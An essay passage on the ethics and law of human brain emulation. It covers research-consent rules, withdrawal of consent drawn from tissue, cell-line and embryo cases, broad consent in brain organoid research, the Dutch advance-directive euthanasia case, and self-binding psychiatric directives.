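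In the United States, review boards apply the Common Rule, regulations on human research that many federal agencies share. It defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses (Stanford's *Human Subject* gives the full wording). A dead donor doesn't qualify, so a laboratory could scan a preserved brain without the donor ever counting as a subject.

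Living people who appear in the donor's memories might qualify, though. If a dead man's stored scan contained his wife's secrets, researchers who extracted them would be obtaining identifiable private information about her, so the rule could protect her but not him.

It is unclear whether a running copy would be a "living individual". If the term is read biologically, no software could qualify, even if it had feelings. If the source were still alive, researchers who questioned the copy would be generating private information about the source, so the source would be the human subject. The copy would be protected only indirectly, through the source, and would lose that protection when the source died. Treating the copy as legally the same person, as Walker suggests, might help, but a court would still have to decide that this person was alive.

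Private projects might escape the rule anyway. The rule, as reproduced by the Social Security Administration, covers research that a federal agency "conducts, supports, or otherwise regulates", so a foundation with its own money could probably ignore it. Rothblatt thinks the Food and Drug Administration might end up approving mindware. But that agency's definition of research, which Marshall University quotes, also requires at least one human subject.

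If regulators extended the rules to emulations and took the comparison with a newborn literally, the limits on research with children would apply. Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 46*, a reprint of the regulations, lists four kinds of permissible research on children. A board may approve a study with minimal risk, or one with greater risk that might benefit the child directly. It may also approve some riskier studies with no direct benefit if they are likely to yield knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Any other study must offer a chance to address a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare.

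Waking the first copy of a human mind would carry more than minimal risk. Rothblatt would presumably say that it offers a direct benefit, namely life. But a board considering an experimental treatment for a sick baby can ask what will happen to the baby without it, whereas a mind that nobody has created loses nothing if the board refuses. Counting existence as a benefit could also excuse almost any experiment that left the subject with a life barely worth living.

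Research without a direct benefit must produce knowledge of "vital importance" for understanding or improving the subjects' condition, according to the text from Saint Louis University. Being an emulation might count as a condition, but the researchers would have caused it. That leaves the last category, which a local board can't approve. HHS, the US health department, explains that the board or its institution can request a federal review, and the Secretary may then approve the study with conditions. So if the first copy is like a newborn, national officials would decide whether to approve the study.

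Rothblatt writes that boards exist partly to consent for people who can't, but the comparison with research on children gives the board a different job. The parents give permission, the child agrees if able to, and the board checks that the researchers have arranged for both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), both parents normally have to agree to riskier studies without direct benefit to the child. A study therefore needs approval from someone who cares about the particular child as well as from a committee.

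A copy has no parents to decide for it. The source could fill that role but badly wants the experiment to succeed, so a ward of the state may be a better model for the copy than a newborn with parents. When wards take part in the riskier kinds of study, US rules require an advocate who has no ties to the researchers or to the organisation acting as guardian.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international statement of research ethics, sets similar limits. Under its 2024 revision, people who can't consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. If a participant later regains the capacity to consent, researchers must ask as soon as possible whether they agree to stay in the study.

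That last requirement suits emulation better than the newborn comparison does. A baby takes many years to become able to decide for itself, but a faithful copy of a competent adult might be able to within minutes of waking. In that case, a proxy could consent to waking the copy, but any later experiments would need the copy's own consent.

The Declaration also lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal, and patients who do so must not receive worse care. A copy can't withdraw by going home, as a human volunteer can, because it runs on the laboratory's computers. If the only way to leave is to be switched off, the copy isn't free to leave. The operator would have to set money aside beforehand to keep the copy running after it stopped taking part. Rothblatt's 2008 article partly addresses this by including access to communication, information and company, and perhaps a promise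 to try to provide a body. Her "sleep-mode" might spare a copy pain, but the copy couldn't ask to be woken.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) says the Declaration arguably already covers research on an emulation, because the emulation would be identifiable human data. This reading protects the source's privacy but doesn't make the copy a participant with a right to withdraw.

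### Choosing the first subject

Feygin and colleagues mainly ask whom to upload first, which they treat largely as a safety problem because they expect the first upload to become superintelligent. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude people with dementia, significant brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They would also bar researchers and their families so that nobody feels pressure to volunteer, much as the Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA.

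Feygin and colleagues' most useful idea for consent is a long final stage in which the remaining candidates live with each other and the research team, modeled on NASA's year of training for early astronauts. The researchers would get to know the candidates, and the candidates would have time to back out. After the scan it might be too late, because ethical rules could forbid turning off an emulation even if the person scanned regretted it. Feygin and colleagues also suggest requiring informed consent from close relatives, who would lose their privacy too. Requiring a spouse's consent is reasonable, but giving a veto to everyone in a person's memories would rule out almost any volunteer.

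Some of the selection criteria work against the copy's interests. Feygin and colleagues would like a donor who could be considered passive and is averse to conflict. A copy of such a donor might be safer for everyone else, but it would be less likely to object if the operator mistreated it. A board concerned with the copy's welfare might prefer a stubborn donor with a history of saying no to people in authority.

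In its criteria, the team also assumes that the donor will survive the scan, since it plans to support them for life. But the ruling against Donaldson suggests that a destructive scan of a living volunteer would be unlawful. The first subject is therefore more likely to be someone preserved after death, who might have died old or ill and without any screening or training.

In that case the team would have to choose from what people left behind. It could start with whoever had given the clearest and best-informed instructions about being run as software, even if somebody else had a healthier brain or a more cheerful temperament. A mindfile might help whether or not Rothblatt's hypothesis is true, since 600 hours of recorded reflection would be much better evidence of what a person wanted than a signature.

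Feygin and colleagues also consider what should happen if the emulation stops working on its assigned project because it no longer sees the value. They ask whether it would be ethical to terminate it and whether it is bound by a contract that it "had no part in signing", but leave both questions open. If the emulation were a research participant, the contract couldn't hold it to the experiment, because volunteers can't sign away their right to stop.

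### Whether review boards protect subjects

Chomanski (2022) concludes in *Sims and Vulnerability* that there is little solid evidence that review boards would protect emulated people. The paper cites one scholar, Zywicki, who is very critical of the boards' record, and three later papers indicating that nobody has a workable way to measure how well boards do their job.

This doesn't show that boards fail. Much human research must go through a board, so there are few comparable studies without review. And when a board prevents a disaster by rejecting a plan, the injuries it prevented don't appear in any data.

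Child protection is a more worrying comparison. Chomanski cites several studies in which mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Children also usually have relatives or teachers who might notice a problem, while a copy might have contact only with its operator.

Chomanski makes a broader argument about power through a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, on condition that a man called Balthasar holds a device that can kill the child or alter its personality. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, it depends on what restrains him. A supervisor is only a partial solution, because supervisors can be selfish or ignorant too. Chomanski would therefore rather let emulated people choose between competing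 protectors than rely on a single board.

The argument applies with some force to review boards, which often belong to the institution whose research they approve. At Terasem, many people in the institution would also be hoping to be revived. An outside board would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would still have to know what was happening to the copy.

Ethics boards would find it difficult to oversee a running copy with their usual methods. They mostly review plans on paper, and for riskier studies US rules require another review at least once a year. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through 1,000 years between annual reviews. An operator could also torment a copy for an afternoon and then restore it from that morning's saved state, leaving it with no memory of the torment.

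A board for emulations would therefore have to work more like a resident inspector than a committee that meets once a month. It would need a log of every start, pause and restart that the operator couldn't alter, and a way for the copy to contact the board directly. It would also need monitoring that could stop an experiment within seconds, since at that speed an hour's delay would be about six weeks for the copy.

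## Taking consent back for stored tissue and frozen embryos

A volunteer who withdraws from a study usually leaves material behind, such as blood in a freezer. The source of an emulation would leave a stored scan, and an operator could start a copy from it years after the source had changed their mind. No court has dealt with such a scan, but two decisions from 2007, one about tissue samples and the other about frozen embryos, gave the people who had provided the material very different powers to withdraw consent.

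### Samples as gifts

William Catalona, a prostate surgeon at Washington University in St Louis, began collecting tissue and blood for research in 1983. The collection became the world's largest for prostate cancer research, with about 3,500 samples of prostate tissue, 100,000 samples of blood or serum, and DNA from about 4,400 men. More than 30,000 people enrolled in the university's studies. At most 3,000 of them had been Catalona's own patients.

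In 2003 Catalona took a job at Northwestern University in Chicago and wanted to take the samples with him. He sent patients and other participants a form they could sign to request that their samples be released to him. He estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 people received it, and about 6,000 signed. Washington University sued to establish that it owned the collection.

Much depended on what the participants had signed when they gave the samples. The consent forms used the word "donation" and included a waiver of any claim to the tissue. A brochure described "a free and generous gift" that other institutions might also use, perhaps 10 or 20 years later. But participants also read that they could withdraw their consent at any time.

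In *Washington University v. William J. Catalona* (2007), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the samples were gifts to the university. Under Missouri law, a gift is complete once the giver intends it and delivers it and the recipient accepts it. After that, the giver normally can't revoke it. The judges added that Catalona had signed agreements acknowledging the university's ownership and had routinely destroyed samples to make space without asking the donors. The 6,000 release forms therefore had no effect. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2008.

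Withdrawing gave participants only limited control over their samples. They could stop answering questions, refuse to give more samples and forbid further research on the samples they had already given. Under the brochure and some of the consent forms, they could also have their samples destroyed. They couldn't get the samples back or send them to another laboratory, and withdrawing didn't erase results already obtained. A patient who trusted Catalona but not the university could keep the tissue from the university only by keeping it from Catalona too.

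The Eighth Circuit treated the right to have samples destroyed as a condition attached to the gift. That right came from the university's paperwork, and seven of the eight patients who joined the case had signed consent forms that didn't mention it. If courts treated a stored scan the same way, the source's power to have it deleted would depend on the wording of the operator's form.

### Cells that other people have copied

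Unlike a tissue sample, which runs out, a cell line keeps dividing, so laboratories can copy it and pass it on much as they could a computer file. Surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen during treatment for leukaemia. According to a case summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, Moore's doctor worked with a researcher to study his cells for purposes unrelated to his care and to profit from them. They developed a cell line, and two companies paid for access.

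In *John Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected Moore's claim that the defendants had wrongfully taken his property. He could still sue his doctor, Golde, for breach of duty and lack of informed consent, because Golde allegedly hadn't disclosed his research and financial interests before Moore agreed to the procedures. Moore's consent claims against the researcher, the university and the companies failed as he had presented them, though the court let him try to amend them. This suggests that the source of a scan could sue a doctor who hid a plan to sell the file, but would find it harder to sue the buyer.

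In 1951, doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her knowledge, and laboratories have been growing them ever since, according to PBS News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026). Her estate has made legal claims against companies that used the cells. It argued that one of them, Thermo Fisher, had unjustly enriched itself by selling products from the cells long after their origin was well known, Fortune (2026) reported.

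Thermo Fisher settled with Henrietta Lacks's estate in 2023, and Novartis did so in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026) reported a third settlement, with Viatris, that March. A fourth case, against Ultragenyx, remains active, according to Seeger Weiss, the estate's lawyers. All three settlements are confidential, so they don't show whether a court would have accepted the estate's argument. The family is seeking a share of the profits rather than the return of the cells, which have spread too widely for anyone to collect. A source whose scan had spread as widely might receive compensation while strangers kept running copies.

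### Embryos and the moment of use

In October 2001, a clinic in Bath told Natallie Evans that both her ovaries had tumours that could become cancerous. Surgeons would have to take the ovaries out, though there was time to extract some eggs first. A nurse explained that Evans and her partner, J., would each have to consent to fertility treatment, and that either could withdraw consent until the embryos were placed in her womb. Evans asked about freezing unfertilised eggs instead, but the clinic didn't do that. J. reassured her that they wouldn't split up.

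The clinic created six embryos that November, and surgeons removed her ovaries two weeks later. Doctors advised her to wait two years before trying to become pregnant. The couple separated in May 2002, and in July J. asked the clinic to destroy the embryos.

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a clinic needs written consent from both gamete providers to store an embryo and to use it. Either can withdraw consent by notifying whoever is keeping the embryo, but consent to use can't be withdrawn once the embryo "has been used" in treatment or research. The English courts held that an embryo is used in treatment when it is transferred to the woman. J. had withdrawn his consent before any transfer, so the clinic was legally obliged to destroy the embryos. Evans lost in the English courts and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

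In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Natallie Evans by 13 votes to 4. The majority accepted that the right to respect for private life covers both the decision to become a parent and the decision not to. Either Evans or her former partner would lose completely, whichever way the case went. European countries also disagreed about how late consent could be withdrawn. In Austria and Estonia a man could withdraw only until fertilisation, while in Denmark and France either partner could withdraw until implantation. The majority therefore held that Britain had wide freedom to choose its own rule.

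The majority also saw advantages in a rule without exceptions. Everyone who provided eggs or sperm would know in advance that nobody could use them without the provider's continuing consent. Judges would not have to weigh a woman's wish for a genetic child against a man's wish not to have one, interests that the English appeal judges had called "entirely incommensurable". Evans had also known the rule when she agreed to have all her eggs fertilised. But the majority decided only that Britain was entitled to adopt this rule, and acknowledged that Parliament could have chosen another.

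The four dissenting judges accepted the Act in general but thought that applying it to Evans was disproportionate, because it ended her only chance of having a genetic child while J. could still have children with somebody else. J. had known this when he reassured her, and without that reassurance she might have looked for another way. In a similar Israeli case described in the ruling, the judges sided with the woman by seven votes to four.

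British law has since changed in two ways that would be useful for brain scans. Patients can now store embryos for up to 55 years if they renew their consent at least every ten years, according to Resolution's *Embryo on Separation* (2024), a briefing for family lawyers. If one of the two gamete providers withdraws consent to storage, the clinic may keep the embryo for another 12 months but can't use it in treatment unless both agree, as Natalie Gamble Associates' *The principle of consent* explains. This time to reconsider would matter even more to someone about to delete the only scan of a brain.

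### Withdrawing a scan held in three places

Neither decision mentions brains or software, so applying them to a brain scan means extrapolating. Suppose a hospital can scan a woman's brain without harming her. She signs a form much like Washington University's, and the hospital stores the file. Later it sends copies to a university and a company, and the company starts running its copy.

As long as only the hospital has the file, the *Catalona* rule would let her forbid further research on it. She could have it deleted if the paperwork gave her that right, but she couldn't make the hospital send it to a laboratory she trusted more. Under the *Evans* rule, she could withdraw her consent to storage, and the hospital would have to delete the file whatever the paperwork said. Neither rule would let her make anyone run it.

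The difference grows once the university and the company have copies. The *Catalona* judges didn't decide what happens to samples already at other institutions, but research practice suggests a likely answer. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (Cohn, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) quotes model wording from the US National Institutes of Health, which warns participants that researchers might still use data and samples "if they have already been shared". So the hospital would stop sending out copies, but the university and the company could keep theirs.

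An embryo clinic needs valid consent for as long as it stores an embryo, so under the *Evans* rule the university and the company would each need the woman's continuing consent. Under the British government's 1987 plan for the law, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes, a clinic that learned of a withdrawal would also have to tell any other clinic to which it had supplied the donor's eggs or sperm. A hospital with the same duty would have to alert the university and the company, and both would have to delete the file. The hospital could alert only the recipients it knew about, so it would need a record of every copy.

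If running the company's copy counts as research on donated material, the *Catalona* rule would let the woman order the company to stop, and perhaps to delete the copy, even after it had started running. By then the copy might be a person who wants to go on living. The rule would also make the company the owner of that person for as long as the woman raised no objection.

Under the *Evans* rule, she could no longer withdraw consent to the copy that is already running. She could still have the hospital's and the university's files deleted, because British law allows people to withdraw consent for particular embryos. If each start counted as a separate use, she could also forbid the company from starting a second copy.

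The *Evans* rule seems to me the better model. Before anyone runs the file, the woman has by far the strongest interest in what happens to it, but once it is running, the copy may have more to lose than she does. It may be impossible to tell whether the copy has experiences, but because a mistaken deletion can't be undone, that uncertainty is a reason to end her power over the copy when it starts. Whether the copy can have itself stopped is a separate question.

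### Where the comparisons fail

One purpose the British government gave for the embryo cut-off was to protect a woman's right to make her own decisions about her pregnancy once the embryo is in her womb. The cut-off doesn't exist to protect the embryo, and under English law even a foetus had no independent rights before birth. Running an emulation involves no pregnancy, so the copy's own interests would have to justify a cut-off. Starting a copy of an adult is like implantation and birth at the same moment, but the copy can already talk and remembers signing the consent form.

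Copying the Act's wording would also create a loophole. Under the Act, providers lose the right to withdraw consent once an embryo has been used in treatment or research. A laboratory that traced the neurons in a scan would arguably have used it for research, so the person scanned would lose the right to withdraw before anyone had run the scan. A law on scans would have to define use as the first run, and settle whether running a fragment of the brain for a fraction of a second counts.

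Even with that definition, an operator who heard that the source was having doubts could start the copy within seconds. J. had eight months between the creation of the embryos and his letter, partly because Evans needed time to recover. A law could create a similar delay by requiring the operator to announce the date of the first run and obtain fresh consent shortly before it. An operator who started early would still have brought somebody into existence, so the law would have to penalize the operator and not the copy.

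A scan also differs from an embryo in having one source rather than two genetic parents. Evans had as strong a connection to the embryos as J. did, but an operator who wants to keep a scan may have only an investment to protect. So before the first run, the source has a stronger case for withdrawing consent than J. had.

That changes once a copy is running, because the copy might need one of the remaining files as a backup. If the copy wants to keep the file and the source wants it deleted, their dispute looks much more like the one between Evans and J. Requiring consent from both would sensibly let either block further duplicates. But it would also let the source delete the copy's only backup, which would raise the dissenting judges' concern about last chances. I would require both to agree before anyone ran the file, but let the copy keep it in storage.

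Most sources of a destructive scan would be dead by the time questions of renewal or withdrawal arose. British law partly addresses this problem for embryos by requiring a storage consent form to state what should happen to the embryo if the person dies or loses capacity. But a ten-year renewal rule would eventually erase every dead source's scan unless someone else could renew consent for them. A representative who could withdraw consent as easily as J. did might also destroy the source's last chance of revival to save on storage fees. It would be safer to let representatives forbid a run but not order deletion, unless the source had left instructions to delete.

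Files differ from tissue in ways that weaken the *Catalona* comparison too. The judges thought donors had kept no right to the samples partly because federal and state rules classed blood and tissue as hazardous waste, which couldn't go back to the donors. A file is easy to send anywhere. But confirming that someone has deleted every copy of a file is much harder than confirming that they have destroyed a piece of tissue, and this problem already arises with recordings of brain activity.

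### Uses that nobody foresaw

Many people who give tissue to research sign a broad consent, which covers studies that nobody has yet described. A brain scan made under such a form might sit in an archive for decades before anyone could run it. Whether the form would then permit running it depends partly on the law and partly on whether the people who sign such forms would accept uses they hadn't imagined.

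Brain organoids are small pieces of living tissue with some features of a human brain. Researchers grow them from stem cells, often made from donated blood or skin. Scientists widely agree that present-day organoids aren't conscious, but someone who gave blood for unspecified research might still be surprised to learn that researchers had used it to grow brain tissue.

Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025), in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, surveyed 326 people in Japan, 91 percent of whom had never heard of organoids. After an introduction to the research, 15 percent were willing to donate cells under broad consent, which would let an institution decide for itself how to use them, possibly to make brain organoids. Thirty-six percent were unwilling, 37 percent said it would depend, and the rest didn't know. An earlier question implied that donors would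 first hear about the particular study, and only 24 percent refused to donate. Of the 74 people who explained why they rejected broad consent, 34 wanted to know more about the research and 19 didn't want to leave the decision to researchers.

The survey can't show how much of the resistance was about brains, because Kataoka and colleagues had no comparison group that considered broad consent without hearing about organoids. Some participants may dislike broad consent for any purpose. The choice was also hypothetical, and the sample had too many university graduates and people in their forties to represent Japan.

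People who had taken part in organoid research were much more comfortable. In interviews with 67 American donors and parents of donors, participants generally accepted broad consent if the research was meant to improve health, according to Seattle Children's *Publication Q&A* (2023). But they also wanted regular updates, assurance that nobody would cross ethical boundaries, and a way for child donors to take over decisions at 18. These participants had already consented once, so they were probably more favourable than the public. *Public perceptions and expectations* describes workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark where only 7 of 51 participants chose broad consent without limits.

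These studies suggest that many people will accept a range of medical research they can't foresee, but that fewer will accept every possible use. Running a scan is much further from ordinary research than growing an organoid is. Some people fear that an organoid might inherit the donor's memories or personality, which Kataoka and colleagues call scientifically unfounded, but a successful emulation would have both. I therefore wouldn't read consent to "future research" on a scan as consent to run it. The US Code of Federal Regulations already requires researchers to disclose what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, and almost anyone would want to know that a copy of them might wake up.

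A form could instead list specific uses with boxes to tick, such as mapping the wiring, running isolated circuits and running the whole brain. Cohn and colleagues asked 11 experts and a panel of seven research participants and caregivers about a similar idea for organoids. The panel unanimously wanted such choices to be standard, but the experts couldn't agree. Some worried that restrictions would make samples less useful and be hard to enforce, or that a ticked box was a poor guide to a person's values. The experts did agree that any restrictions must be passed on with the cells when laboratories share them. Passing on restrictions would also be essential for a scan, since the company in the example might never have met the woman whose brain it was about to run.

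*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, reviews 13 studies and describes two other approaches. In consent for governance, donors approve the rules and the oversight body, which then decides on individual studies under those rules. In dynamic consent, researchers keep donors informed, and donors can change their choices over time. The review suggests combining the two and keeping an audit trail that links every use to a valid consent.

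Dynamic consent would suit a living source well, because the operator could ask before the first run. A dead source can't answer, so the operator would have to rely mostly on governance, and the safest reading of a vague form would be to keep the scan and not run it. That default would go against the wishes of people who signed a vague form but would have loved to be run, as many members of cryonics organisations might. They can avoid this only by stating explicitly, while they are alive, that they want to be run.

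## The Dutch dementia case and the authority of an earlier written wish

A person can leave an explicit instruction and later seem to want something else. In April 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The woman had requested this in writing while she could still make the decision. In the nursing home, Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and the woman never said yes. Arends became the first doctor to face criminal charges under the country's 2002 euthanasia law.

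### The request and the death

In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call the woman Mrs Cornel, a pseudonym. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's in 2012, she wrote an advance directive, an instruction for a time when she could no longer decide. In it, she asked to receive euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while still "passably conscious".

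In January 2015 she replaced that condition with "when I deem the time is right". The new version also referred to euthanasia "at my request" (Buijsen, 2022, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*). These phrases caused most of the legal trouble because they could mean that she intended to ask again when the time came. She may have used them because a geriatrician had told her that patients had to confirm their request just before the doctor gave the drugs, which the Dutch medical association then required. By signing the printed form, she also accepted the risk that a doctor would follow the directive even though, with a clear mind, she might have decided differently by then.

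Mrs Cornel entered the nursing home in March 2016, against her will. A former teacher, she treated the other residents as her pupils and hit or bit staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She cried a lot, no longer recognised herself in the mirror, and told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Another doctor found her cheerful. After a month Arends consulted two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, as well as the care team and the family. All agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the directive applied.

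Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what would happen that morning. Mrs Cornel was still half awake 45 minutes later, so Arends injected more sedative. While Arends was giving the drug that induces a coma, Mrs Cornel half rose. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. Buijsen, following the official review, writes that the family helped hold her down while Arends quickly gave the rest. Arends first reported that her patient had resisted, but later said the movement could equally have been a shock reaction. An anaesthetist agreed that it was a reflex.

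### From a reprimand to an acquittal

Dutch doctors must report every case of euthanasia, and a regional committee reviews it. The committee in this case accepted that the suffering was unbearable, but it found the two versions of the directive incompatible and doubted that Mrs Cornel had meant the document to replace a spoken request. It thought Arends should have erred on the side of caution because death is irreversible, and that she should have stopped when her patient moved.

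A disciplinary board then reprimanded Arends. She had told it that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said no, because the dementia meant that such statements no longer had any significance. The board replied that people with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. It particularly objected that Arends had put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without trying to discuss the plan with her, since doctors must attempt that conversation even before compulsory treatment. An appeal board agreed but reduced the reprimand to a warning, mainly because Arends had prepared thoroughly.

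Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder, though they asked for no punishment. The district court in The Hague acquitted her on 11 September 2019, a verdict that Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) discuss in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*. The judges reasoned that if the directive had applied only while Mrs Cornel could choose the moment herself, it would merely have announced a future request. They also found no legal duty to ask her to confirm it, since requiring confirmation from people who can no longer decide would make such directives useless.

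The prosecutors did not appeal. The procurator general, a senior legal officer at the Supreme Court, brought both cases there so that the judges could clarify the law. In April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary warning. But the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that a ruling in this kind of procedure has no effect on the parties, so the warning to Arends still stood.

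The Dutch Supreme Court's summary of its reasoning (2020) sets out when a doctor may follow an earlier written request. The request must specifically cover the situation where advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express their will. Doctors may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient intended, so awkward wording doesn't make it void. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors rather than one. The risk of unpredictable behaviour may justify giving medication beforehand.

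A doctor still can't proceed if the patient's present words or conduct show that their condition differs from the one described in the written request. However, Buijsen explains that a statement made after the patient has lost capacity doesn't automatically withdraw the request. These rules protect a contented patient who never developed the suffering they feared much better than they protect a distressed patient who says "not now".

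Buijsen considers the ruling flawed. The Act applies to patients "no longer capable of expressing" their will, which read literally describes someone in a deep coma, but Mrs Cornel could still talk. Buijsen also objects that the judges relied on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier and never mentioned the right to life or the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported that the regional committees relaxed their guidance that November because of the ruling. Of the 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia reported from 2012 to 2019, only 14 rested on a written directive.

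### Earlier and later selves

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of following the earlier wish. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) pointed out that we can consider a person with dementia as they are now or in light of their whole life, and that these two views may lead to opposite decisions. He later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests in living the kind of life one thinks worthwhile. People often give up pleasures for a friendship or a project, so critical interests normally matter more. Dworkin thought that they still do after dementia leaves the person unable to reflect on them.

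Dworkin's hard case is Margo, a woman with dementia whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier she had asked doctors to let her die if she developed dementia. He argues that respecting her autonomy means honouring the request, and that doing what is best for her also means honouring it, because her own values determine what a good life for her would be. She must have been autonomous when she wrote the directive and must not have revoked it while competent, a condition that is important for emulation.

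Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected in her essay *Dworkin on Dementia* that this neglects the patient the doctor is treating. Margo can no longer care about the life story that her death is supposed to complete, but she can still enjoy her life. Dresser also doubted that most people shape their lives around such a story, or that they know enough about dementia when they write a directive. Someone deciding ten years ahead may not have questioned a doctor or reconsidered the decision, as a patient deciding about treatment today can.

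Jaworska also challenges Dworkin in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that people with Alzheimer's disease may still be able to value things and so can form new critical interests. If she is right, a doctor who overrides a patient's present wishes may be disregarding the patient's values as well as their comfort.

Wijsbek and Nys take a middle position. They think that critical interests survive until the person revokes them, and that treating patients against their earlier refusal violates their autonomy. But they also think that nobody has a right to be killed, so a doctor who declines to end a contented patient's life does not wrong her. They see no conflict in Mrs Cornel's case, because her values and her suffering were both reasons to follow the directive. That makes her case a poor test of Dworkin's view, which is most controversial when the patient is happy.

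The objection drawn from Derek Parfit's work is that the directive may subject the patient to a stranger's instructions. If being the same person requires strong psychological connections, such as memories, severe dementia may break so many of them that the person who signed the directive no longer exists. Dworkin acknowledged that any theory of the rights of people with dementia must deal with this objection, though he believed that identity survives. Wijsbek and Nys answer that we are human beings, whose continued existence depends on biology. Mrs Cornel may have stopped being a person in the psychological sense, but she was still the same living individual, and she had worried about that individual's future.

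For an emulation, the psychological and biological tests of identity give the opposite results. A faithful copy would have the source's memories and character, so the psychological test that threatens Mrs Cornel's directive would favour treating the copy as the person who signed, at least if there were only one copy. But the copy would not have the source's body, so Wijsbek and Nys's biological reply, which supports her directive, would make the copy someone else. Neither result gives the source's instruction authority over a copy that objects, because a continuing patient may still refuse and a new person was never bound by it.

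Wijsbek and Nys discuss the claim that dementia is a transformative experience, one that changes how people judge the life it brings, so that nobody can assess it properly in advance. They reply partly by quoting the ethicist Ron Berghmans, who wrote that by the time you might change your mind, "you don't have enough mind left to change." The question is simpler for a copy that had spent a week inside a computer, because it would still have a whole mind and would know more than its source about what that life was like.

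### Directives meant to override a later refusal

Psychiatric patients who expect to object to treatment later can write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, in which they agree in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in specified circumstances. A woman with bipolar disorder might know that she refuses medication whenever she becomes manic, and that she has usually spent her savings by the time doctors can legally intervene. She can describe the early signs and ask doctors to act on them even if she objects at the time.

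Dutch law has provided for psychiatric directives of this kind since 2008. Under the current rules, an independent doctor first confirms that the patient has decision-making capacity. The directive must state when treatment should start, what it should be, how long it may last and when the document expires. A judge must authorise the treatment after a second psychiatrist's review, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025). The patient must meet the same conditions to revoke a directive as to make one.

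Because of the safeguards, authorisation can take more than four weeks, as Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. This is a serious problem for a document meant to catch a crisis early. They compare the Netherlands with Germany, where patients can't arrange involuntary treatment on their own terms, and with England and Wales, which had no specific provision at the time, although a directive could inform the doctors' decision. Few Dutch patients use the option. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in a separate paper with the same title, interviewed seven who did, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees thought it gave patients more control.

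Washington State lets patients choose beforehand whether they can revoke a directive while incapacitated, but the Washington State Legislature's *Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment* strictly limits how hospitals can use the directive. Before a hospital can use it to admit someone who refuses, professionals must find that the person lacks capacity. Anyone found to have capacity can stay only if they agree at the time, and the directive can't hold a patient for more than 14 days. The hospital must also discharge a patient who asks to leave and acts on that wish, even if the patient lacks capacity. Separate detention laws can override these protections.

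The best evidence on what patients think is a British survey reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 patients and carers completed it over six weeks (a response rate of 5.61 percent). The analysis covered 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. One question was whether it was a good idea for people to have their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness".

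Of the 932 respondents, 719 (77 percent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral, 90 said no and three gave no answer. The researchers then asked why and could use 565 of the written explanations, of which 463 supported the idea, 37 were ambivalent and 65 opposed it. Among the supporters, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking, but 26 of the opponents thought their judgement when unwell could still be valid. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed a right to make even bad decisions.

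The survey had too few replies to show what most people with bipolar disorder think. The question also began by saying that some people consider self-binding a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Still, many of those who answered knew what they were agreeing to. Of the 565 who explained their views, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had experienced formal detention. No source could have comparable experience of being a copy before signing a consent form.

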